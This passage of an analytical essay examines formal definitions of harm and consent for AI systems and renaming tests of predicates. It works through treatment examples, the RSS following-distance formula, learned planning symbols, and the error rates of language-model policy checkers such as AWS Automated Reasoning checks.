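Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default utility d instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms somebody if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the outcome is below d
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

To test the causal condition, we switch to the alternative action and may hold some other variables at their actual values. This is allowed because of cases that philosophers call pre-emption. In one such case, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. If we only remove the heart attack, the cannonball kills him, so the heart attack seems to have done him no harm. If we also hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

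They also define strict harm, which further requires that, with nothing held fixed, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

The two definitions give different results for treatment 1. Suppose a doctor could choose either treatment or none, and let d be the utility of recovery. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients under the definition by Beckers and colleagues. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, because four in five of the allergic patients would have survived treatment 1. This definition therefore does not make the distinction between the treatments that Richens and colleagues wanted. They object that people usually describe a medicine's harms by comparing it with a placebo or no treatment, and that comparing it with the best alternative for each patient is a different measure.

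In their sharper example, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so he dies either way. With a rescue attempt as the default action, the officer's decision has a harm of zero. The other definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. If the officer then attempts the rescue, the second sniper doesn't shoot either and the soldier lives, so by this definition the officer harmed him. That seems wrong, even though holding facts fixed in this way gives the right answer about Batman. We can't avoid this result by lowering d to the utility of death, because then the sniper who killed the soldier would not have harmed him.

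### Renaming harm, and then the other terms

If we write G7 for h, the formula still gives 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. If we call the relation G8, the conditions that Beckers and colleagues list still decide the same cases. Beth's theorem concerns this situation, in which an explicit definition fixes a term. If the hospital defines Harms(a,p) as h > 0, the definition also covers cases that the hospital's axioms missed. A poisoned meal counts as harm, although the robot touches nobody, because it leaves the patient worse off than an ordinary meal would have.

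If we rename utility as G1, the default action as G2 and the outcome as G3 inside the definition, the formula gives the expected amount by which G1 would have been higher if G2 had happened, counting only cases where it would have been higher. The formula is not restricted to patients or their welfare. If someone mistakenly sets U to 1 for death and 0 for recovery, harm and benefit change places. The calculation is still correct at every step, but it now gives treatment 1 a harm of 0.3 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.4.

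Richens and colleagues describe two stories that come close to a renaming test of their own definition. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both stories, Bob's outcome is 2 if nothing happens to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The equations are the same and "only the variables have been re-labeled". Yet Richens and colleagues think Alice intuitively harms Bob by robbing him, and accept that she intuitively does not harm him by shooting him.

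If the default is that Alice does nothing, the formula gives a harm of zero in both stories, because Bob would have ended up with 0 instead of 1. Richens and colleagues therefore let the modeller leave out some causal paths. If we ignore Alice's effect on Eve, Bob would have kept 2, and the harm is 2 − 1 = 1. They use this restricted measure for the theft and the unrestricted one for the shooting. Someone who had only the renamed equations could not tell which measure to use.

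The choice of default utility, d, can also determine whether an act counts as harm. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two examples have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Beckers and colleagues conclude that Batman harms an American waiter, who can expect a tip, but not a waiter in a country where customers don't usually tip. He doesn't harm Robin either, unless Robin is his caddy and has received new clubs every season. These verdicts differ only because d differs, and Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it.

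The verdict can depend on which actions a model includes. An autonomous car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, also called Bob, is injured. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer's model includes only swerving and doing nothing, so in that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob's model adds a third action, alerting him in time to steer, which he believes would have let him escape unhurt, so in his model the car strictly harmed him.

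| Term | What somebody has to decide | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| utility | which outcomes are better for the patient, and by how much | the patient's own preferences |
| default | what to compare the outcome with | a clinical guideline, a contract or local custom |
| available actions | what else the robot could have done | tests of the robot |
| causal model | what would have happened otherwise | experiments together with assumptions |
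| causal paths | which indirect effects count | a moral judgement about the kind of case |

Most of the moral content is now in the utility, the default and the choice of paths. The causal model is factual, but it can be hard to establish. Suppose the hospital knows only the recovery rates, which are 50% without treatment and 80% with treatment 2. If only patients who are not robust have the allergy, both rates stay the same but the harm of treatment 2 falls from 0.1 to 0. If only robust patients have it, the harm rises to 0.2, again without changing the rates. Comparing groups in a trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but testing patients for robustness and the allergy could.

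The hospital cannot leave out the causal model either. Richens and colleagues prove, under fairly weak conditions, that any objective computed only from context, action and outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good for the patient on average.

### Changing the default

The two-treatment example has three possible default actions. Richens and colleagues calculate the harms of both treatments when the default is no treatment, and the other entries follow from the same model.

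| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

Under the last default, treatment 1 harms the patients who are resistant but neither robust nor allergic, a share of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two hospitals with the same patients, drugs and recovery rates can disagree about which treatment is harmful. A hospital that uses "no treatment" as its default will conclude that only treatment 2 is harmful, while one that uses treatment 2 as its default, because that is its standard care, will conclude that only treatment 1 is harmful.

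An action does no harm compared with itself, so the diagonal is all zeros. If nobody has fixed the default, we can choose whatever the robot actually did as the default, and its harm is zero. The other definition has the same weakness, because its utilities run from 0 to 1 and no outcome falls below d if we set d to 0. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes harm impossible on both definitions. In each case, line (2) of the robot's rules never requires consent, just as when Harms was undefined.

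### Whether definition only moves the problem

These results support the complaint that defining "harm" this way leaves "default" and "utility" undefined. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who may choose causal paths can tailor the result, and Richens and colleagues reply with an example about default utilities. Bob has one dollar, Alice steals K dollars by hacking into his credit card, and Eve gives him K dollars. Bob ends up with the dollar he expected to have, so if the default utility d is 1, the theft did him no harm. To count it as a harm of K, we would have to set d to at least 1 + K, which depends on how much Alice steals.

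If people choose the default only after they have judged a case, they learn nothing new from the definition. That would repeat Frege's problem, in which "Harms" means whatever makes the rules true.

But the questions in the table are easier to answer than "Is this harm?", and different people can answer them. A pharmacologist can study the allergy, patients can rank the outcomes, and an ethics committee can choose the default before the robot starts work. Beckers and colleagues regard the flexible default as a feature because it shows what a disagreement is about. In one of their cases, a hospital's software misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the result with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with the outcomes possible under its policy of using the software, which is more accurate than humans overall. The family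 and the hospital may agree on every fact about the tumour and still need to settle which comparison is fair.

The ethics committee may not need to agree on a default to agree on which treatment is more harmful. Suppose its members can't decide between no treatment and treatment 1 as the default. The first two rows of the table give treatment 1 a harm of zero under either default, and treatment 2 a harm of at least 0.1, so treatment 2 is more harmful in both cases. No such calculation was possible with an undefined predicate.

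The definitions seem to be real progress for medicine, because doctors already use placebos and standard care as comparisons. They are harder to apply to a household robot. If it doesn't bring somebody a glass of water, it may have harmed them or only failed to benefit them, and most homes have no guideline for deciding which.

### Later criticism and use

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that there isn't always a single standard of care, because doctors often accept two treatments as equally good. It concludes that if giving an accepted treatment is enough to satisfy "first, do no harm", then the principle can't simply forbid counterfactual harm, since the other treatment might have suited the patient better.

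A more recent objection concerns choices among three or more treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine six possible results for a patient with tuberculosis, from death (1) to a complete cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| none | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
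| weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Whatever the background factors, at least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, ending with a treatment that is more harmful than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. If the utilities are the numbers from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so no option is harmful compared with another.

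The objection works against definitions that count only the patients who are harmed. Richens and colleagues' formula also includes how much each patient loses, and with these utilities it gives equal expected harm and expected benefit for every pair of treatments. The doctor in the example also changes the default at every step. With one fixed default and a fixed λ, each treatment gets a single score, its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm, so the doctor's preferences can't form a cycle.

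The interventionist definition of harm does not account for the patients whom treatment 2 kills. Both treatments in the original example raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8, so neither is harmful in this sense. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argued that interventionist and counterfactual analyses always agree about harm, and that supporters of either will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. For the claim about decisions to hold under the definitions given here, the example of the two treatments would have to count as a controversial setting.

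Other researchers have used or adapted the definitions for AI systems. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about programs that learn from results which actions to take. It compares two actions and defines the harm rate as the share of people for whom the action that works better on average works worse. There is no separate default, but somebody still has to choose the two actions and the outcome to measure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model of the world, using a baseline decision and a two-valued utility that experimenters are assumed to track. Under this definition, a decision could be harmless according to the system's model and still hurt somebody.

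*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by contrast, gives no mathematical definition of harm. The designer specifies a harmful event H, possibly in ordinary language, on the grounds that the choice is a normative decision that humans should make. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it, compared with abstaining, is expected to raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. This approach still relies on a default, since abstaining has the same role here as the default action in the formula.

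### Definitions of consent

The robot's line (2) also contains Consents, and a definition of harm makes that word more important. Suppose an injection would leave Ben better off than no injection, whatever his background factors. The injection's harm is then zero, so line (2) allows the robot to inject him against his will. The hospital could prevent this by adding a large penalty to Ben's utility function for treatment he has refused, but the function would then depend on consent.

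No definition of consent comparable to these definitions of harm seems to exist. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, has a formula that looks like one:

Authorized(d) if and only if Σ sᵢ · [Consentᵢ(d)] ≥ θ · Σ sᵢ

The sums run over everyone the decision d affects, sᵢ is person i's stake, and the bracket is 1 if that person consents and 0 otherwise. Suppose the decision is whether the robot moves Ana's bed, and Ana's stake is 3 and her neighbour's is 1. If only Ana agrees, the consenting share is three quarters, which is enough for θ = 0.5 but not for θ = 1, the unanimity that Farzulla's axiom requires. The formula defines Authorized, so we can rename that term without loss, but Consentᵢ is one of the terms it leaves undefined. Farzulla acknowledges that the bracket doesn't distinguish enthusiastic agreement from reluctant acceptance, or from consent given when all the options were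 unacceptable.

Other proposals describe what a consent covers. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents it as a list of six items: the person, the permitted actions, the place or body region, the period, the exclusions and whether the robot may pass the permission on. Ana might allow this robot, and no other, to give her injections in her left arm between nine and ten, except of one particular drug. A program can check each of these limits, so the list offers much more than Consents(a,p). But it records a consent that Ana has already given, and doesn't define what counts as giving consent.

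*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) deals with software agents that accept each other's terms of service. It proposes records for the policy, the consent and later adherence to it, and specifies the consent's life cycle in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems change over time. The proposal would let an auditor trace which version of a policy an agent accepted, but this kind of consent is very different from a patient's consent to an injection.

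Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what kind of thing consent is. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) contrasts the view that consent is a mental act with the view that it is a communication. The first leaves unclear how a private decision can give anyone else permission, and the second leaves unclear what to do about a patient who signs the wrong form by mistake. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), which is about consent between people and robots, distinguishes actual consent, a person's subjective willingness, from the words or gestures that express it. On that view, the hospital's signed form is evidence of consent, so grounding Consents in the form replaces willingness with a signature.

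*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* also lists criteria for consent, including that others can observe it, that nobody coerces the person, that the person's beliefs are true and complete, and that the person meets legal conditions such as a minimum age. A causal model could express some of these. To test the criterion about beliefs, we could ask whether Ana would still have agreed if she had known about the side effects, with her preferences held fixed. Coercion would be harder to express. The robot might tell Ana that she will get no dinner unless she agrees to the injection. This is a threat if she could expect dinner anyway and an offer if dinner is an extra, so a definition of coercion would also need a default.

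## Terms fixed by measurements, classifiers or language models

The definitions of harm depend on terms such as "utility" and "default", whose meanings people still have to decide. An engineer can sometimes end a chain of definitions with an instrument's measurement or a program's output instead. Renaming a predicate usually doesn't change the program's output, because the program doesn't use the name. Language models are the exception, because they infer what a predicate covers from its name and description.

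### A following distance in metres

The law of negligence requires drivers to use "reasonable care", and courts decide what that means case by case. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed formulas for reasonable care so that one can prove that a self-driving car drives carefully. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

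RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car with other cars on every side can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes an accident, and for a car that follows another in a single lane, this means keeping a safe distance. The distance is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision in the following bad case. The front car brakes, at a rate of up to a_max,brake. The rear car accelerates at up to a_max,accel for a response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

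d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)}

The first two terms after the zero add up to the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The next term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at at most 2 m/s² and brakes at at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at at most 8 m/s². The formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375, or about 40.4 m.

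If we write G1 for "safe distance", the car's computer still gets 40.4 m. The speeds come from sensors and the other values from a list of settings, so the calculation doesn't depend on the English word "safe". The main theorem, that a car never hits the one in front if it responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe, also still holds. Responding properly means accelerating no harder than a_max,accel during the response time, then braking at a_min,brake or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The theorem assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake.

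That last assumption is a judgement, because the rear car can't determine how good the front car's brakes are. The table shows how much the settings matter when both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Change to the settings | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 40.4 m |
| front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m |
| no limit on the front car's braking | 65.4 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² at least | 22.0 m |
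| response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |

Without a limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would make normal traffic impossible. They argue that regulators should choose the values. Renaming shows that "safe" has a definition, but it doesn't help with that choice, because it leaves the number unchanged, whether that is 8 m/s² or a figure too low for cars with good brakes.

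The settings still need correct labels. If somebody swaps the two braking limits, the sum becomes 10 + 0.25 + 27.5625 − 50, which is negative, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The proof assumes that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake, and a program that checks this inequality would catch the mistake even if the settings were called G2 and G3.

The English words also helped Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out their definitions. They first considered the rule that a rear car is responsible if it hits the car in front. Then they imagined two cars driving slowly up a hill, with the front one starting to roll backwards until they collide. Common sense blames the front car, so the rule was wrong. If "responsible" had been called G4 from the start, nobody would have had a reason to reject the rule.

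Their later definitions cover cars that drive towards each other, and other researchers have since verified parts of the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions along a lane. It distinguishes the two cases by the sign of each car's velocity, which is easier for a computer to determine than which car is "behind" the other.

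### Predicates called b0 to b8

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) describes a robot whose predicates never had English names. The system's name refers to STRIPS, a 1971 planning language in which each action has preconditions and effects. The robot learns from records that each contain a picture taken before an action, the action's number, and a picture taken afterward. It gets no list of objects or description of the scene. In the simplest task, three identical blocks stand in three regions, and the robot has 18 actions for picking up blocks and putting them down.

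Learning has three stages. First, a neural network sorts the pictures into states so that it can predict the next state from the current one and the action's number. From 5,000 records it found 16 states, the correct number. Next, a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, describes each state with nine true-or-false values, b0 to b8, and gives each action preconditions and effects. One action, for example, requires b2 and b4 to be true and makes both false. The preconditions and effects should reproduce every recorded change and rule out an action in any state where the records don't contain it. Finally, Ajith and Chamzas train an image classifier to predict the solver's nine values from a picture.

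The robot can then plan from two new pictures, one showing the current arrangement of the blocks and one showing the desired arrangement. The classifier turns each picture into nine values, and a search program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the first set to the second. In tests, all the plans for the block task worked. The symbols are grounded because the classifier ties them to pictures and the action numbers tie them to the robot's movements. Names such as "pick4" appear in the printed rules, but Ajith and Chamzas added them only for human readers.

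If we know that the rules are about three identical blocks in three regions, we can work out what some symbols mean by following the 18 actions through the 16 states. Each of b6, b7 and b8 is true when all three blocks are in a particular region, and each of b3, b4 and b5 is true when a particular region contains at least two blocks. But b0 is true in ten of the states, and no short English phrase seems to describe those ten, although the robot plans with b0 just as well as with the other symbols. Blocks behave the same way in all three regions, so we can't tell from the rules which region is on the left. We can learn that only from the classifier and the robot's movements.

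We can therefore rename b4 as we like, as long as the classifier's output for b4 is attached to the new name. If we connected the rules for b4 to the classifier's output for b5, the robot would look for the second block in the wrong region. The names also don't carry over between tasks. Ajith and Chamzas warn that b4 in the block task is unrelated to the b4 that the robot learned for laying a dinner table.

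They also tested the solver when it had to reproduce the recorded changes but didn't have to rule anything out. For a simulated dinner table with 101 states, it used only two different descriptions for all 101 states. Its rules allowed 6,864 combinations of a state and an action that were absent from the records, compared with 9 before, and none of the resulting plans worked. Requiring at least 101 different descriptions did not reduce the 6,864, and planning remained poor. The hospital's rules had a similar weakness when Harms was open.

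The grounding is reliable only near the states the robot has seen. The classifier was right 99.7% of the time under slight disturbances to the camera, friction and object positions, as long as the objects were in one of the 101 arrangements. If the robot dropped something between two places on the table, the classifier became unreliable and the robot could not recover.

It is hard to say what the right answer for b0 would be in such a case, because the solver assigned it only to the recorded states. If a hospital trained a classifier for Harms instead, people could look at a new case and object that the classifier was wrong about harm. But the hospital would need people's judgements or injury reports to train it. If the hospital learned its predicates only from which actions the robot can perform, as STRIPS-WM does, they would draw distinctions that are useful for planning but might miss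 harm, because whether an injection hurts Ana may make no difference to what the robot can do next.

### Rules that a language model writes and applies

Developers now use language models to connect written rules with the conversations and actions of AI systems. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, and produces a set of predicates, each of which must be decidable from a user's request and the AI system's response. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar translation into Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Its test case was a policy of 88 rules for a medical agent, for which earlier researchers had written 23 formal rules by hand.

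A program then checks the Cedar rules for syntax errors, conflicts and vacuous rules. These checks are useful, but they would give the same results if we renamed every term consistently, so they can't detect when the language model interprets a predicate's name differently from how the policy's author meant it.

This matters if a language model also decides when a predicate is true. Unlike a program that reads injury reports, the model uses the predicate's name to reach its verdict. Suppose the hospital uses a model to decide Harms(a,p) from the ward notes, which mention that Ana winced when the needle went in. The model may answer "yes" because it has learned how people use the word "harm". If the hospital renames the predicate G3 without explanation, the model has only the two rules to go on, and they also fit market stalls and families.

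### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents this effect most clearly. It sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version under the same title.

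A language model first turns the policy into rules and a list of variables. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for parental leave:

isFullTime ∧ (tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee writes that she has worked for the company for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her that she can take parental leave. Language models translate the conversation into the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18 and the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then finds that the claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the result is "valid". If the claim contradicted them, the result would be "invalid". If it neither followed from them nor contradicted them, the result would be "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be right or wrong depending on facts the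 conversation doesn't give.

The solver can be better at this part than a language model. An and colleagues describe a pensioner who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The full senior discount brings the price to $35.75, so a chatbot tells him that he can't afford it. But he could also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them reduces his discount but lowers the total to about $35.34. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper way to pay. Newer models may not make this mistake. The solver would have found the same payment if every variable had been named with a number, because the English meanings of the names are used only before the solver runs.

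The names and descriptions affect the translation step, which comes before the solver runs. AWS calls the descriptions the "single most important factor in translation accuracy". If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a language model may translate "2 years" as tenureMonths = 2. The rule then doesn't apply, and the solver returns "satisfiable" for a correct answer. The opposite error would be worse. If an employee wrote "20 weeks" and the model translated it as tenureMonths = 20, the solver would approve parental leave for somebody who had worked there for less than five months. In both cases the rule and the solver's reasoning are correct.

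AWS advises companies to fix such an error by rewriting the description to include the unit, the conversion from years and other ways people refer to the same thing. Its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* also recommends tenureMonths over tenMo and isFullTime over ft, because clear names help both the translation and human reviewers. AWS, which sells the service, offers this as practical guidance and gives no measurements of how much the names matter.

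Wording can also affect the rules. The service splits a long policy into passages and formalises each one separately. Then it compares the text of the variables, merges those that seem similar enough and renames any that have the same name but seem different. Suppose one passage produces a variable for an employee's months with the company and another produces one for her months in her current job. If the service merges them, the premises about an employee with 18 months at the company and 3 in her current job will contradict each other. If it fails to merge two variables that mean the same thing, some conclusions no longer follow. Renaming variables in a finished policy doesn't change its logic, but renaming them before this comparison might change which ones are merged, and therefore the rules.

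If the names and descriptions are poor, a language model has little structure to rely on instead. An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document and got 1,968 variables but only 1,467 rules. This is fewer than one rule per variable, even sparser than the dozen axioms about harm.

### How often the translation goes wrong

To reduce translation errors, the service has several language models translate the same text and uses a solver to check whether the translations agree. An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-answer pairs, 377 of them correct. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using automatically written policies that no one had corrected.

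| Agreement required | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| all three translations | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| two of three | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) |
| only one translation made | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |

The paper's main figure is a "soundness" of over 99%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. With three translations in agreement, it was 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. A customer who has just received an approval may care more that 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. The checker approves only a low share of correct answers by design, since the company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person.

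The service's own developers ran these tests and made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They note that a chatbot's real mistakes may look different. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 18 to none and raised correct approvals from 11 of 44 to 20 of 44. Only about a third of the questions were kept out of the correction process, so these results probably overstate the improvement for new questions.

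Translations can agree and still be wrong when a variable has a misleading name, because all the language models read the same variable list. If a variable called activeMonths is meant to exclude parental leave but the description doesn't mention this, the models may all make the same mistake, and the service will report full confidence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a different check. A language model formalises a statement, translates the formula back into English and formalises the result again, and they then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can reveal where a translation went wrong, but it could miss a misleading name for the same reason.

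Even a perfect translation covers only what the variables can express. In an example from AWS, a student claims he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service also takes the employee's 18 months from what she wrote in the chat, and somebody would have to check the payroll to find out whether it was true. In its reports, AWS uses "grounding" for the connection between a variable and the policy sentences that support it, so a variable can be well grounded in this sense even if nothing checks its value against the world.

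### Renaming as a test of a rule checker

For a service like this, the working specification includes the labelling, although the labelling is not part of the logic. A company can change which answers the service approves by editing a description, just as it can by editing a rule. AWS's version system is consistent with this, because a numbered version of a policy fixes the variables as well as the rules. The working specification also includes the language models, since a new model may apply an old description differently.

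A developer can measure how much the names contribute by renaming them in steps:

1. Collect questions and answers for which people have decided the correct verdicts. Keep the rules, the language models and the required level of agreement fixed.
2. Run the original policy several times to see how much the verdicts vary without any change.
3. Replace each variable's name, such as tenureMonths, with an arbitrary one, such as v2, but keep its description. Named values such as PARENTAL need new names too.
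4. Delete the descriptions as well, and run the same questions again.

Old names may also occur inside the descriptions, and the developer has to replace them before the third step. An extra run with the original names but no descriptions would show the effect of the names alone.

The developer should also give the solver the original translations with only the names replaced. By the renaming theorem, the verdicts must stay the same unless a time limit stops the solver. If they differ for any other reason, the renaming contains a mistake. Any further change in the complete service's verdicts then comes from the translation.

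If the verdicts stay the same after the third step, the descriptions were sufficient and the names only helped human readers. If the verdicts change, the names carried information that the descriptions lacked, and the developer can add it to the descriptions. After the fourth step, the service should ideally report that it can't translate the text. It would be worrying if it still approved answers, because the language models would be guessing what v2 means from the rules or the order of the variables.

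The developer should compare translations as well as verdicts, because some changes in translation don't affect the verdict. Under the parental leave rule, for example, translating "18 months" as 24 gives the same verdict as translating it correctly. Translations can also differ in many more places than verdicts, so the developer would need fewer questions to notice an effect. Suppose renaming doubled the wrong approvals in An and colleagues' test from 10 to 20. If we treat all the decisions as independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 or 6 between two such runs, so an increase of 10 would not be conclusive. The evidence would be weaker still because each question was asked three times.

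An and colleagues report no test of this kind, and it is unclear whether anybody has published one for a rule checker, although researchers have renamed symbols in planning problems and program code. Such a test seems worth doing, because *LPG* (2026) reports that just reordering the list of rules changed the accuracy of some checkers by up to 7.4 percentage points. These checkers read the rules in English and have no solver, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Automated Reasoning checks. But the order of the rules should matter as little as the choice of names, and a hospital that uses a language model to decide Harms would have good reason to try both renaming and reordering before relying on the verdicts.

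## How much information names carry and how much structure gives back

Language models use names that a solver ignores, so the names must contain information useful to a reader. Researchers have measured part of this information on the Semantic Web, a long-running effort to publish facts online in a form that computers can reason with. Others have tested whether a program can recover names from the structure around them.

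### A tent, a shop and a red wolf

Each fact on the Semantic Web consists of a subject, a property and an object. In *Are Names Meaningful?*, de Rooij, Beek and colleagues (2016) give an example with three facts: item1024 has the type Tent, the property soldAt links item1024 to shop72, and shop72 has the type Store. They then print the same facts under other names, with jufn1024 for item1024 and Ufou for Tent. They argue that the two versions have the same formal meaning, although only the first leads people to think of a shop that sells a tent, which would be a mistake if whoever wrote the facts had meant a dinosaur wading through a shallow lake.

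The new names "jufn" and "Ufou" are less arbitrary than they look, since they are "item" and "Tent" with each letter moved forward one place in the alphabet. De Rooij and colleagues remark that a random-looking name may be an encrypted version of a meaningful one, so a test can show that names are meaningful but never that they are meaningless.

Semantic Web researchers call what a reader gets from the names "social meaning". According to *SocialMeaning*, a page on the wiki of the W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, formal meaning concerns all possible worlds and social meaning concerns the actual one. The W3C first planned to let whoever owned a name decide what it meant. Parsia and Patel-Schneider (2004), in *Meaning and the Semantic Web*, report that a draft standard from January 2003 had a section on this, which the W3C dropped after critics objected that it left no room for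 disagreement. That left only the formal meaning, which restricts interpretations so little that a document could use "invoice" for something that makes the seller owe the buyer money.

Parsia and Patel-Schneider proposed that documents import shared axioms from one another. They added that agreement on meaning would also require the same "external intuitions", which no document on the Semantic Web supplies. Those intuitions play the same role as the labelling does for the robot's rules.

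Many Semantic Web names are also web addresses, which gives them one use that G-symbols lack. The W3C Wiki describes a document that calls something both a Dog and a RedWolf. Another document, stored at the address in those names, states that dogs are *Canis familiaris*, that red wolves are *Canis rufus* and that nothing is both. If using a name commits an author to the document at its address, the first document commits its author to a contradiction. Renaming the two terms in the first document alone removes the contradiction, because the new names no longer lead to the second. To preserve the logic, we would have to rename the terms in both documents.

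### Two ways to encode the types

De Rooij and colleagues tested how well a name predicts the formal facts about the thing it names. For every name that occurs as a subject, they recorded its set of types and, separately, its set of properties. For item1024, the only type is Tent, and the properties are type and soldAt.

They then compared two ways of encoding the types in a data set as a string of bits. The first ignores the names and gives shorter codes to more common sets of types, so a set that belongs to a share s of the subjects takes −log₂ s bits each time. The second groups names that begin with the same characters and gives short codes to sets of types that have already occurred in the same group. If the second encoding is shorter, the names contain information about the types. They ran the same comparison for the properties.

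Suppose a hospital's data set has 1,000 subjects. Half have names that begin with "patient/" and the type Person, and half have names that begin with "drug/" and the type Medicine. Encoding the types without using the names takes one bit per subject, or 1,000 bits. Encoding them using the names takes only a few dozen bits, mainly to establish which type goes with which prefix.

A short data set could show a small saving by chance. If names and types were independent, the probability of saving k bits or more would be at most 2⁻ᵏ. De Rooij and colleagues rejected independence when this bound was below 0.01, which requires a saving of about 6.6 bits. For a saving of 30 bits, the bound is below one in a billion. The test is cautious because the first encoding can use the exact frequencies in the data set without counting the bits needed to state them, while the second has to estimate its frequencies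 from the data already encoded.

They applied the test to 544,504 data sets with between 1 and 129,870 facts each. It usually rejected independence in data sets with at least hundreds of facts, often by an enormous margin. Smaller data sets had too few facts for a conclusive result, and 6,351 data sets contained no type statements. For data sets with more than 1,000 facts, they also calculated how much of the information about types or properties the names could replace. It was more than half in many data sets and nearly all in some. The names helped much less where the types or properties were very varied, and it is unclear whether those names were less informative or the second encoding was too crude to use them.

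The number of data sets makes the evidence look broader than it is. De Rooij and colleagues noticed clusters of similar results, which they thought might come from one publisher releasing many data sets with the same structure. Their conclusion that most names are informative would probably still hold with fewer data sets.

### What the saved bits leave out

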